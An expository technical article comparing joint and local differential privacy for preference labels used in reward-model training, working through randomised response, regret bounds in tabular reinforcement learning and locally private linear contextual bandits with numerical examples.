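# Joint versus local differential privacy for training reward models on human preferences: what the local model costs

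## Preference labels and the two places where privacy can be imposed

A reward model scores an AI system's responses according to how well people would like them. Developers train it on choices people make between two responses to the same prompt, and from many such choices it learns to predict which response people will prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then adjust a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

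These choices can expose the people who make them. Someone who keeps preferring replies on one side of the abortion debate reveals a political or religious view, and someone who can tell good advice about a rare disease from bad may well have the disease. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on this exposure by adding randomness, which can be done in two places. A trusted collector can gather the true choices and randomise only the results it publishes, or each person can randomise each choice before anyone else sees it. The second arrangement requires less trust but loses more accuracy, and the size of the loss depends heavily on what the data are for.

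### From a choice to a reward model

A labeller is any person whose choices a developer uses for training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two main groups: professional annotators, whom developers often hire through data vendors, and ordinary users, who sometimes see two answers side by side in a chat application and choose one. Annotators often also rate how strongly they prefer a response. A typical five-point scale runs from a strong preference for response A, through a tie, to a strong preference for response B. Some early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties. Before training, developers usually reduce the rating to a single bit, the preference label, which records which response won. The complete training record is then the prompt, the two responses and the label. The label only compares the two responses,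 so the winner may still be wrong.

To turn such records into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a numerical reward r, and that a labeller prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

P(1 over 2) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a gap of 0.8 gives the better one a 69% chance. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, so labels carry information only about differences. Under this assumption labels are random even before anyone thinks about privacy, since people disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves.

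The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts its parameters to minimise the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all records, which makes the observed labels as probable as possible under the model. Suppose the current model scores two responses 1.2 and 0.4. If the labeller chose the first, the loss is 0.37 and training widens the gap slightly. If the labeller chose the second, the loss is 1.17 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient a little over twice as large. The simplest private mechanism flips some labels on purpose, and each flipped label moves the rewards in the wrong direction.

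Labels are also expensive. Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract with a data vendor, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. A privacy method that makes each label less informative therefore costs money as well as reducing accuracy.

### What ε limits

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, an updated version of their 2006 conference paper, give the basic definition. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set S of possible outputs,

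Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come only from the procedure's random choices, so the guarantee does not depend on how the data arose or on what an attacker already knows. Changing one person's data can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 55 at ε = 4. A smaller ε means more privacy. Many theorems use the slightly weaker (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality.

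The value of ε limits how well an attacker who sees the output can tell whether a particular labeller chose response A or B. If the attacker accepts a 5% chance of saying "A" when the truth is B, then at ε = 0.5 they can detect a true A at most about 8% of the time, barely better than the 5% they would get by guessing. At ε = 4 the limit is about 98%, which provides almost no protection.

Differential privacy does not hide facts about the population. Dwork and colleagues use the example of Alice, a known smoker. If a study links smoking to lung disease, anyone can conclude that Alice is at risk, whether or not she took part. Similarly, a private reward model can still reveal what labellers in general prefer, which is its purpose.

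The definition is also closed under post-processing, which means that any further computation on a private output stays private at the same ε. A developer who holds only randomised labels can therefore train on them as often as desired with no further loss of privacy.

The phrase "one person's data" does not specify what is secret. Much of the work on preference data uses label privacy, under which the two datasets differ in a single preference label and the prompts and responses are public. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, defend this choice by arguing that prompts typically come from a pre-collected dataset that is already public. That is plausible when hired annotators work through a standard list of prompts, but much less so when users type their own, so *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback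 via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) protects the whole record. Label privacy also protects only one label at a time, though one person may supply many. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) leaves person-level protection to future work.

### Who has to be trusted

In the central model, a collector holds everyone's raw data, and only the output it releases has to be differentially private. For preference data, the collector would be the AI developer or its data vendor, and the output would be the trained reward model. *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, explains that labellers must then trust that the collector will not misuse or share the data and that nobody will break into its servers. Differential privacy gives no protection against a break-in, because the servers hold the raw labels.

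The joint model adapts the central model to systems that give each person a separate output. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) introduced it for a mediator that collects players' private preferences and recommends an action to each of them. A good recommendation must depend on the player's preferences, so anyone who saw it could learn a lot about those preferences. Ordinary differential privacy covers every output, so it would force the mediator to give a player nearly the same advice whatever that player wanted. Joint differential privacy instead requires that, for each player i, the outputs to all the *other* players, taken together, barely depend on i's data. Player i's own recommendation is exempt because only player i sees it. The protection holds even if all the other players pool what they know, as long as player i does not publish the recommendation.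 *Coordination Complexity* (2015) notes that this exemption is the only way the joint definition is weaker than the ordinary one.

*Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees* (Vietri, Balle and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and observing rewards. Users arrive one after another, and each interacts with the learner for a fixed number of steps. The actions sent to all other users, together with the final policy (the learned rule for choosing actions), must not reveal user t's data. This includes actions sent to users who came before t, because earlier and later users could otherwise combine what they saw. For example, suppose a system shows each user a running total plus one random number drawn at the start. The users just before and just after t can subtract their totals, which cancels the random number and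 exposes user t's data.

The exemption for a person's own output matters a great deal in interactive systems, since ordinary differential privacy makes learning impossible when good actions depend on private information about the user. It matters much less when a developer trains one reward model on a fixed set of labels and releases it, because every labeller receives the same model. Leaving out labeller i's copy removes nothing from what the others see, so joint privacy requires the model itself to be differentially private, just as central privacy does. A related result, the billboard lemma, shows how to get joint privacy from central privacy. As *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (2014) presents it, if a system publishes a differentially private signal and then computes each person's output from that signal and the person's own data, the whole system is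 jointly private. A developer could thus publish a private reward model and let each user's device combine it with that user's own history.

In the local model, each person or their device randomises the data before the collector receives them, so nobody has to trust the collector. The privacy definition applies only to that randomisation. In *Local Differential Privacy for Regret Minimization in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Pike-Burke and colleagues (2020) argue for the local model on the practical ground that, under the joint model, the owner of a service still has the raw data and could use them to train another system with no privacy guarantee. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies the local model to preference labels, unlike earlier work in which the learner could read them. Because of post-processing, a locally private system is also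 centrally private at the same ε, so the case against the local model rests on accuracy.

Researchers commonly measure lost accuracy by regret in interactive learning and by the suboptimality gap in training on a fixed dataset. Regret after T users is the sum of ρ* − ρ_t from t = 1 to T, where ρ* is the expected reward of the best policy and ρ_t is the expected reward of the policy used for user t. This sum is the total expected reward lost while the system was learning. The suboptimality gap is the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the final policy.

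### Randomised response

The standard local mechanism is older than differential privacy. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed it as a way to ask embarrassing yes-or-no questions in surveys. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) describes a version in which the respondent gives the true answer with probability 2/3 and the false one with probability 1/3. No single answer proves what the respondent's true answer is, but the analyst knows the probabilities and can estimate the share of people whose true answer is "yes".

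The procedure is the same for a preference label. The labeller's device reports the true label with probability p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite label otherwise. The ratio of these probabilities is e^ε, so the report is ε-differentially private. Warner's odds of two to one correspond to ε ≈ 0.69.

Flipping labels creates a bias, which is easy to calculate. Let q be the true share of labellers who prefer response A. Reports of "A" come from A-preferrers who reported truthfully and from B-preferrers whose labels flipped, so their expected share is

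m = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + (2p − 1)(q − ½).

The flips pull the share towards one half, shrinking its distance from one half by the factor 2p − 1. To undo this, the analyst takes the observed share m̂ and multiplies its distance from one half by the reciprocal:

q̂ = ½ + c(ε)(m̂ − ½), where c(ε) = 1/(2p − 1) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The corrected estimate is right on average, but the multiplication also magnifies the random error in m̂. With n labels and a fairly even split, the standard error of an observed share is about 1/(2√n), and the correction raises it to about c(ε)/(2√n). Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, offsetting the factor of c(ε) takes c(ε)² times as many labels. So n randomised labels give about the same precision as n/c(ε)² raw labels, and n/c(ε)² is the effective sample size.

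| ε | Chance of a true report | c(ε) | Labels needed per raw label, c(ε)² | Effective size of 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 20.0 | 401 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 4.1 | 16.7 | 600 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2,140 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 5,800 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.04 | 1.08 | 9,290 |

For small ε, the factor is close to 2/ε, so halving ε roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. Above about ε = 2, the increase in labels needed is modest, but the privacy guarantee is also weak.

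The figure n/c(ε)² is exact only for an even split. For any split, the variance of the corrected estimate is [q(1 − q) + (c(ε)² − 1)/4]/n, against q(1 − q)/n for raw labels. The added term does not depend on the split, but the raw variance shrinks as labellers agree more, so local privacy increases the variance by the smallest factor when the split is close to even. If 90% of labellers prefer response A, then at ε = 0.5 it takes about 45 randomised labels to match the precision of one raw label, compared with 17 for an even split.

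A better local mechanism would not help much. Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, note that any locally private mechanism for a binary label reduces to a form of randomised response. They also cite a lower bound of order c(ε)/√n on the error of any local method for estimating a mean.

### Ten thousand labels at ε = 0.5

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of people prefer response A to response B. The developer has one label from each of 10,000 people, and the true split is close to even. Without privacy, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.005, or half a percentage point, from ordinary sampling error.

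In the central model, the developer counts the votes for A and adds noise to the count. Changing one person's label changes the count by at most one, so Laplace noise centred on zero with scale 1/ε = 2 is enough. This noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 votes, or 0.0003 as a share of the 10,000 votes. The squares of independent errors add, so the total error rises only from 0.00500 to about 0.00501.

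In the local model, each person's device flips the label with probability 0.38. Correcting for the flips multiplies the standard error by 4.1, to about 0.020. If 52% of people prefer A, the central estimate is four standard errors from an even split, while the local estimate is only one away and could easily have come from a population with no preference. The developer would need about 167,000 labels, some 17 times as many, to recover the original precision. At a constant price per label, a $500,000 contract would then cost more than $8 million.

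The gap also widens as the data grow. Dwork and colleagues compare the same two mechanisms for estimating a count and find that the error of randomised response grows with √n, while the size of the Laplace noise does not depend on n. For a share, central noise therefore shrinks like 1/n and sampling error only like 1/√n. At ε = 0.5 the two are equal at 32 labels, and with more labels the central noise soon becomes small relative to the sampling error. Local privacy multiplies the sampling error itself, so its relative effect does not shrink as labels are added.

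Joint and local privacy differ in a similar way in interactive learning. Vietri and colleagues found that joint privacy adds a term to regret that becomes negligible as the number of users grows, whereas Garcelon and colleagues proved that local privacy multiplies regret. Neither result concerns preference labels. Estimating a single share is also much simpler than training a reward model, which has to learn how much people like responses that no labeller has compared and may have a great many parameters.

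The local penalty may be worse in that setting, because Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved that for some learning problems local methods need exponentially more data than central ones, and NIST observes that practitioners seldom use the local model for machine learning. But the penalty may also stay moderate, because the exponential result requires the whole example to be secret, while label privacy hides a single bit that the Bradley–Terry model already treats as noisy. The question is whether, in reward-model training, privacy with a trusted collector still adds only a penalty that shrinks with more labels, and whether the local penalty is still a factor close to c(ε) or something much larger.

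## Tabular reinforcement learning: an added cost against a multiplied cost

Researchers have worked out the contrast between an added and a multiplied loss most fully for tabular reinforcement learning, in which the learner keeps a separate entry for every pair of situation and action and never generalises between entries. The learner sees a number for how well each action went, rather than a comparison of two responses. The setting is useful because it has both upper bounds, which guarantee that a particular algorithm loses no more than a certain amount, and lower bounds, which give a loss that no algorithm can avoid.

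### Episodes, counts and bonuses

K users arrive one after another, and each takes part in one episode of H steps. At every step the user is in one of S states, the learner chooses one of A actions, and the user receives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves at random to a new state. In a medical application, the state could be a patient's condition, the action a treatment, and the reward the improvement that follows. The average rewards and the chances of moving between states are the same for all users, but the learner does not know them. The privacy guarantee must cover each user's states and rewards.

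The learner works from counts of how often users took each action in each state and where they went next, and from the total reward they received. After n tries of an action in a state, the average observed reward is off by roughly 1/√n. The algorithms in this section all handle that uncertainty through optimism, which means they add to each estimated value a bonus about as large as its possible error and then choose the action with the highest total. A rarely tried action has a large bonus, so the learner tries it, and the bonus shrinks. Regret is roughly the sum of all the bonuses. Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is about 2√n, regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes. Without privacy, the best achievable regret is of order H√(SAK) when the transition probabilities are the same at every step.

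Privacy makes the counts noisy. If noise can shift a count n by E, it shifts the corresponding average by about E/n, and the bonus needs an extra term of that size. These extra terms add up much more slowly, because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is only about ln n. Their total is therefore E times a logarithm, so the amount privacy adds depends on how E grows with the number of users, K. *Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Chowdhury and Zhou, 2021) uses this to analyse both models with a single algorithm, changing only the component that adds the noise. E grows with a power of log K under joint privacy and with √K under local privacy.

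### Joint privacy: noise that barely grows

Vietri and colleagues built the first algorithm of this kind, PUCB (Private Upper Confidence Bound). The collector computes its policies only from private counters.

A private counter has to publish a running total after every episode without exposing any one user. It groups the episodes into blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds noise once to each block's sum. To publish the total after 13 episodes, it adds up a block of eight, a block of four and a block of one. Adding noise separately to each total would take more noise, because one user affects every later total. With a million episodes, each user falls into only about 20 blocks, and each published total contains at most about 20 noise terms. The error therefore grows with a power of log K, where K is the number of episodes.

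PUCB needs 2SAH + S²AH such counters, or 6,000 with ten states, five actions and ten steps. A user passes through only H states in an episode and so can change only H of the visit counts. The noise in each counter therefore has to scale with H, regardless of the total number of counters. Dividing the privacy budget among all the counters would require far more noise.

Vietri and colleagues derived an upper bound on regret of order

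H²√(SAK) + S²AH³/ε,

leaving out logarithms and a smaller term. The privacy parameter appears only in the second part, which hardly changes as users arrive. Chowdhury and Zhou later found a gap in the proof. At one step it treated the noisy estimates as if they were the true rewards and transition probabilities, and so dropped an error term. They concluded that PUCB's first term should be larger by a factor of √S, and they gave a different algorithm that does achieve the original bound. The correction left the ε term as it was.

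Joint privacy makes some additional lost reward unavoidable. Vietri and colleagues proved a lower bound on this loss whose privacy term is SAH/ε, times a logarithm of the number of episodes. The proof compares two versions of a problem that differ only in which action is best, by a margin α. Under joint privacy, a single user can only slightly influence how the system treats everyone else, and only about a fraction α of users would respond differently in the two versions. The system therefore has to try an inferior action about 1/(εα) times before it can safely behave differently in the two versions. In the hard example, each try loses about Hα in reward, so α cancels and the total loss is about H/ε for each action in each state, however close the actions are in quality.

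These early algorithms still had higher regret than the best non-private ones, for reasons unrelated to ε. Their bonuses were set for the largest possible variance in the value of the next state. *Near-Optimal Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning* (Qiao and Wang, 2022) used an estimate of the actual variance instead. This required transition estimates that are proper probabilities, but noisy counts can be negative or fail to add up. The algorithm repairs the counts by solving a small optimisation problem, which increases the error by only a constant factor. The resulting regret is of order √(SAH³K) + S²AH³/ε, and its first term matches the non-private lower bound for transition probabilities that may change from step to step. As K grows, the ratio of private to non-private regret therefore tends to one, apart from logarithmic factors. According to *Towards Differentially Private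 Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (He and Zhou, 2026), this remains the best result for the tabular setting.

### Local privacy: less evidence from every user

In the local version, which Garcelon and colleagues introduced, the learner sends its current policy to the user's device. The device runs the policy on the user's true states, so the user still gets personalised actions, and then sends back noisy versions of the counts for that episode. It adds noise to the counts because adding it directly to the sequence of states would produce sequences that the real system could never generate. Each user contributes separate noise to every count, so E grows with √K, as the error of randomised response does in a vote count. The privacy cost therefore never becomes negligible.

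Garcelon and colleagues proved that a better algorithm cannot remove this cost by comparing two worlds. In each, a sequence of choices leads to one of roughly SA final options, which ends in success or failure. Success gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step. In the first world, every option succeeds half the time. In the second, one option unknown to the learner succeeds with probability ½ + Δ, so a learner that misses it loses about HΔ per episode.

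The proof measures evidence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount by which an observation favours one world over the other. The divergence adds up over episodes, but only episodes that try the secret option contribute, each by about 2Δ². The learner cannot reliably tell the worlds apart until the total is around one. If it spreads its K episodes evenly over SA options, each option gets K/(SA) tries, so the learner can miss an advantage of about Δ = √(SA/K). Over K episodes it then loses K · HΔ = H√(SAK) in reward, which is the non-private bound.

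Local randomisation shrinks the divergence in every episode. Garcelon and colleagues used an inequality under which the randomised report carries at most 4(e^ε − 1)² times the divergence of the raw episode. For small ε this is a severe reduction. An advantage can then be larger by a factor of about 1/(e^ε − 1) and still escape notice, and regret rises by the same factor. The lower bound becomes, up to a constant,

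H√(SAK) / min(e^ε − 1, 1).

Adding users does not remove the factor, because every report loses the same share of its evidence. Under joint privacy, the learner receives the raw episodes, so it loses no evidence and only has to add noise when it uses them.

The inequality is loose for moderate ε. At ε = 0.5 it allows the randomised report to carry up to 1.7 times the original divergence, which is no restriction. The proof as written gives a privacy penalty only when ε is below about 0.41. Richard (2026), in *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy*, uses a sharper inequality from Asoodeh and Zhang, with a factor of ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))². This equals 1/c(ε)², the factor by which randomised response reduces the effective sample size. At ε = 0.5, a report carries at most 6% of the evidence in the raw episode.

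### The cost of hiding the state

Even with the sharper inequality, the two-worlds argument above understates the local cost. Every user in Garcelon and colleagues' example starts from the same point, and the policy determines which option the user reaches. The learner chose the policy, so it always knows which option a reported success or failure belongs to. In most applications users arrive in different states, and those states are secret. Richard showed that this raises the lower bound, for small ε, to order

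HS√(AK)/ε,

which is √S times higher than the earlier bound.

The reason is easiest to see with single-step episodes. Suppose a million users are spread evenly over ten states, so that 100,000 of them are in state 3. A learner with raw data estimates the rewards in state 3 from those 100,000 users alone. Under local privacy, the learner cannot tell who was in state 3, so it has to use reports from all million users, and the other 900,000 contribute only noise. With K users and S states, the noise comes from all K users but only K/S of them provide useful signal, so the error in the average is about √K/ε divided by K/S, or S/(ε√K). This is about √S/ε times the non-private error of √(S/K).

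In Richard's algorithm for this case, the device builds such a report by first turning the reward into a single bit. It then prepares a list of S entries, all 0 except for a 1 at the user's state if the bit is 1, and randomises each entry separately. A true 1 stays a 1 with probability ½, and each 0 becomes a 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), which is 38% at ε = 0.5. At that ε, with ten states, a user whose true list contains a single 1 sends more than three false 1s on average. The algorithm's regret matches the lower bound up to a constant and a factor of √(log A), so the best achievable regret for single-step episodes is essentially known.

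The same conclusion follows from a second inequality in the lower-bound proof. This inequality limits the divergence of the reports by the *square* of the total variation distance between the raw data, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two worlds. If the worlds differ by Δ in one state and a user is in that state with probability 1/S, the distance is Δ/S and its square is Δ²/S². The evidence in raw data is proportional to Δ²/S, so hiding the state reduces the evidence by another factor of S and increases regret by a factor of √S.

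The extra factor shrinks as privacy weakens. Richard's full formula, without its constant, is

H√(max(S, e^ε + 1) · SAK(e^ε + 1)) / (e^ε − 1),

and it comes down to the order of Garcelon and colleagues' bound once ε reaches about ln S, or 2.3 for ten states. The factor also depends on the state being secret. In preference data the prompt plays the role of the state, so label privacy, which treats prompts as public, removes the reason for it.

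For episodes with several steps, the lowest achievable regret under local privacy is still unknown. Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order H³S²A√K/ε. Richard reduced this to H²S²√(AK)/ε for ε up to 1, partly by having each user report on only one randomly chosen step, which needs less noise than a report on the whole episode. That is still HS times the lower bound. Without privacy, moving from one step to H steps increases regret by only a factor of H, and Richard thinks it natural to conjecture that the same holds under local privacy. If so, the lower bound is close to the lowest achievable regret, and better algorithms remain to be found. The difficulty is that current methods estimate a probability for every possible move between states, so they have to protect S²A numbers.

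### A million episodes at ε = 0.5

We can compare the formulas using ten states, five actions, ten steps per episode and ε = 0.5, with all constants and logarithms set to one. Regret cannot exceed the total reward at stake, HK, which is 10 million after a million episodes and 1 billion after 100 million.

| Bound | Formula | K = 1 million | K = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy, lower bound | H√(SAK) | 70,700 | 707,000 |
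| Joint privacy, added cost: lower bound (Vietri and colleagues) | SAH/ε | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Joint privacy, added cost: upper bound (Qiao and Wang) | S²AH³/ε | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Local privacy, total: 2021 lower bound (Garcelon and colleagues) | H√(SAK)/min(e^ε − 1, 1) | 109,000 | 1,090,000 |
| Local privacy, total: 2026 lower bound (Richard) | HS√(AK)/ε | 447,000 | 4,470,000 |
| Local privacy, total: upper bound (Richard) | H²S²√(AK)/ε | 44,700,000 | 447,000,000 |

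If the lower bound for joint privacy is close to the true value, joint privacy with a trusted collector adds about 1.4% to regret after a million episodes, while local privacy multiplies regret by at least six. But the best guarantee for joint privacy allows added regret a thousand times larger than that lower bound, so it is not yet proven that joint privacy leads to less regret than local privacy at this scale. The upper bound for local privacy is even less informative because it exceeds 10 million, the maximum possible regret.

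With these values, Qiao and Wang's full bound is about 224√K + 1,000,000, and Richard's lower bound is about 447√K. Beyond about 20 million episodes, the lower bound on regret for any local algorithm exceeds the upper bound for the joint algorithm. The real constants would move this crossing point, perhaps a long way, because Richard's lower bound has a factor of 1/128 and one term in Qiao and Wang's bonus contains the factor 1,000². The numbers show how the bounds scale, but they don't predict the regret of an actual system.

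Garcelon and colleagues assume, as does Richard, that the transition probabilities are the same at every step of an episode. Vietri and colleagues, Chowdhury and Zhou, and Qiao and Wang let them change from step to step, so the learner has H tables to fill and even non-private regret is √H times higher, about 224,000 in the example instead of 70,700. The notation also differs, with T standing for the number of episodes in Vietri and colleagues' paper and for the number of steps, KH, in Chowdhury and Zhou's and Qiao and Wang's. The comparison between joint and local privacy still holds because constant probabilities are a special case of changing ones. An upper bound for the general problem therefore covers the special case, and a lower bound for the special case also holds in general.

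Small simulations show the same pattern. Chowdhury and Zhou used RiverSwim, a standard test with six states in a row. The agent can always swim left to a small reward, but it often fails when it tries to swim right towards a larger one. Over 20,000 episodes of 20 steps, the extra regret became negligible under joint privacy but stayed high under local privacy. Qiao and Wang found the same with their own algorithm over 50,000 episodes. Garcelon and colleagues ran an even smaller problem, with two states, two actions and two steps, for 100 million episodes. At ε = 0.2, their local algorithm's total regret still rose almost in a straight line, and the only sign of learning was a slow decline in regret per step.

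### Beyond tables

A language model cannot keep a table with an entry for every prompt and response, so it matters whether the privacy cost under the joint model stays low when the learner has to generalise. He and Zhou studied learners that choose from a general class of value functions, which predict future reward directly without estimating the transition probabilities. Such a learner has no short list of counts to protect, so it has to search the raw data at every update, and each search uses some of the privacy budget. Their algorithm therefore updates its policy only once per batch of episodes. Larger batches mean fewer searches but leave the policy out of date for longer, and the best compromise gives a privacy cost of order K^(3/5).

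The K^(3/5) bound grows faster than √K, so it does not guarantee that the effect of joint privacy on regret becomes negligible as K grows. At a million episodes, K^(3/5) is about 4,000 and √K is 1,000, and the ratio keeps rising, though slowly. Nobody has shown that the higher regret is necessary. Two earlier papers claimed √K regret for a linear version of the problem, but He and Zhou found that both proofs require a matrix never to shrink as data arrive, and the privacy noise can make it shrink. The √K rate does hold for another kind of linear model, in which the learner can compress its data into a fixed set of running totals and protect them with the same block-based counters used in the tabular case.

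## Linear contextual bandits: a local penalty that was first overestimated

A linear contextual bandit is one of the simplest problems in which a learner has to generalise. T users arrive one at a time, each with a context, such as a medical history or a search query. The learner chooses one action for each user and observes a reward. The interaction then ends, so there are no state transitions to learn. A known function maps each pair of context and action to a vector x of d features, with Euclidean norm at most 1. The expected reward is x·θ, a weighted sum of the features, where the weights θ are unknown and the same for every user. In the generalised linear version, the expected reward is a fixed increasing function of x·θ. If that function is logistic, the expected reward has the same form as a choice probability in the Bradley–Terry model.

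The tabular setting is a special case with one feature for each state-action pair, so d = SA. Usually the features overlap, and one user's reward carries information about many other contexts. Both the context and the reward are secret.

For several years, the best locally private algorithms for this problem had regret of order T^(3/4), compared with √T without privacy. This suggested that the local penalty would keep growing as more users arrived, instead of staying a fixed multiple as in the tabular case. Better algorithms have since reduced local regret to order √T.

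### The user's own action

Shariff and Sheffet (2018), in *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits*, proved that ordinary differential privacy makes regret grow in proportion to T whenever ε is below ln 2, about 0.69, and δ is below 0.25. To see why, suppose there are two equally common types of patient and two treatments, each of which works for only one type. Ordinary differential privacy counts every recommendation as public output, so changing a patient's type can change the probability of any recommendation to that patient by a factor of at most e^ε. If the learner gives the wrong treatment with probability p to either type, then 1 − p ≤ e^ε·p, so p is at least 1/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 0.5, at least 38% of patients, the same as the flip rate in randomised response, get the wrong treatment even if the learner knows which treatment works for each type.

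Joint privacy avoids this result by exempting the action shown to user t. Under local privacy, as in the tabular case, the user's device avoids it by choosing the action itself and sending the server only a randomised report. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Locally Differentially Private (Contextual) Bandits Learning* that the guarantee covers only the report, not the action, which never leaves the device. A locally private algorithm can therefore fail ordinary differential privacy for the sequence of actions, although local privacy is usually the stronger requirement. It still satisfies joint privacy, because the other users' actions depend on user t only through the randomised report.

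### Noise in the matrix

LinUCB, the standard non-private algorithm, needs only two running totals. The matrix V is the sum of xxᵀ over past users' feature vectors x, and it measures how well those vectors cover each direction. The vector u is the sum of yx, where y is the observed reward. The algorithm estimates θ as V⁻¹u and gives an action with features x an optimism bonus proportional to √(xᵀV⁻¹x), which is large when past users provided little evidence in that direction. Its regret is of order d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

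For joint privacy, Shariff and Sheffet protected both totals with block-based counters of the kind used for tables. Noise can push V below zero in a poorly covered direction, and the bonus is then undefined. Their algorithm therefore adds to V a multiple ρ of the identity matrix, with ρ larger than the noise. This pulls the estimate of θ towards zero, and the bonus has to widen by about √ρ to allow for the bias. As *Concurrent Shuffle Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (2023) summarises the analysis, regret then scales like √T·√ρ. With a trusted collector, ρ is about √d/ε, and the regret bound is of order

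d√T + d^(3/4)·√(T/ε).

The privacy parameter multiplies √T here even though the collector is trusted. In the tabular case, the joint cost was only an added term.

Under local privacy every user adds a separate noise matrix, and ρ grows to about √(dT)/ε. Zheng and colleagues adapted the algorithm to this model and derived a bound of order (dT)^(3/4)/ε. They obtained the same order for generalised linear rewards, where the estimate has no simple formula. Their method for this case keeps a rough estimate of θ and improves it with one noisy gradient step per user. It uses this estimate to replace each observed reward with a predicted linear score, and then applies ordinary linear regression. They conjectured that T^(3/4) was nearly the best possible rate, mainly because the local model must protect the context as well as the reward.

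*Generalized Linear Bandits with Local Differential Privacy* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2021) cast doubt on the conjecture by reaching √T regret under the extra condition that contexts are random and diverse enough for feature vectors to cover every direction well. V then grows in proportion to T in every direction, while the total noise grows only with √T, so the noise becomes relatively small. This condition is strong because the feature vectors depend on the learner's choices as well as on the users. As the learner increasingly favours good actions, it may stop gathering evidence in other directions.

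### Directions that few users cover

*On the Optimal Regret of Locally Private Linear Contextual Bandit* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2024) achieves √T regret without the diversity condition. It also shows why T^(3/4) had looked unavoidable, using a problem with only two possible feature vectors, one of which occurs with probability 1/√n, where n is the number of users.

With a million users, about 1,000 have the rare vector. If each device reports by randomised response at ε = 0.5, the corrected count of rare vectors has a standard error of about 2,000, so the learner cannot reliably tell 1,000 from zero. It therefore cannot estimate the reward in that direction, and its prediction there may be wrong by as much as 1. The squared error averaged over all users can then reach 1/1,000, compared with about 2/1,000,000 without privacy. Li and colleagues proved that no local method can guarantee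 a mean squared error below order 1/√n for every distribution of feature vectors.

Standard regret proofs take the square root of the mean squared error as the loss per user. That gives 0.032 here, or 32,000 over a million users, which is T^(3/4). But only 1,000 users have the rare vector, so the actual loss is at most about 1,000, which is √T. Li and colleagues worked with the mean absolute error instead, because the squared-error analysis greatly overstates the harm from large errors that affect few people.

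The regret from joint privacy had been overestimated for the same reason. With a trusted collector, the noise in a count is about 1/ε, so the learner misses only vectors that occur with probability below about 1/(εn). Taking the square root of their contribution to squared error gives a regret term of √(T/ε). But their contribution to absolute error is 1/(εn), which sums over users to only 1/ε times a logarithm.

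A better measure of error does not solve the whole problem. Li and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can get below T^(2/3) if its devices only perturb their raw data without adapting to what the server has learned. Coverage can be poor when many users each provide a little evidence, and plain noise can then cause a large loss. Suppose every user's feature vector has a component of +0.03 or −0.03 in some direction. This component changes each expected reward by at most 0.03, but a learner that ignores it can lose up to about 30,000 in reward over a million users. The component appears squared in the total u, so its signal there is at most 0.03² × 1,000,000, or about 900, which is less than the local noise of around √T/ε = 2,000.

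Rescaling the features before adding noise fixes this. The server sends each device a matrix U that stretches poorly covered directions. The device multiplies its feature vector by U, shrinks the result to length 1, then computes and randomises its report. Because the reported vector never exceeds length 1, the stretching does not require more noise. In the example, the small component of the vector grows to about 0.7, and the signal rises to about 21,000 while the noise stays at 2,000.

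Turning this idea into a good algorithm took several attempts. Li and colleagues sorted feature vectors into layers according to how well earlier data covered them and ran a separate regression in each layer. Their bound contains the factor (log T)^d, which is about 250 billion for ten features and a million users. In *Decision Making in Changing Environments*, Chen and Rakhlin (2025) replaced the layers with a single matrix U and reduced regret to order √(d³T)/ε. However, they proved only that a suitable U exists, and for every user their algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem whose running time grows exponentially.

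Information-weighted regression, which followed in February 2025, makes the method efficient. The server starts with no stretching and collects noisy summaries of rescaled vectors from a batch of users. It then stretches the directions that still have too little coverage and repeats with a new batch. The approximation improves so quickly that the number of batches hardly grows with T. The server then fits θ to the rescaled data and rules out any action whose highest plausible reward is below the lowest plausible reward of another action.

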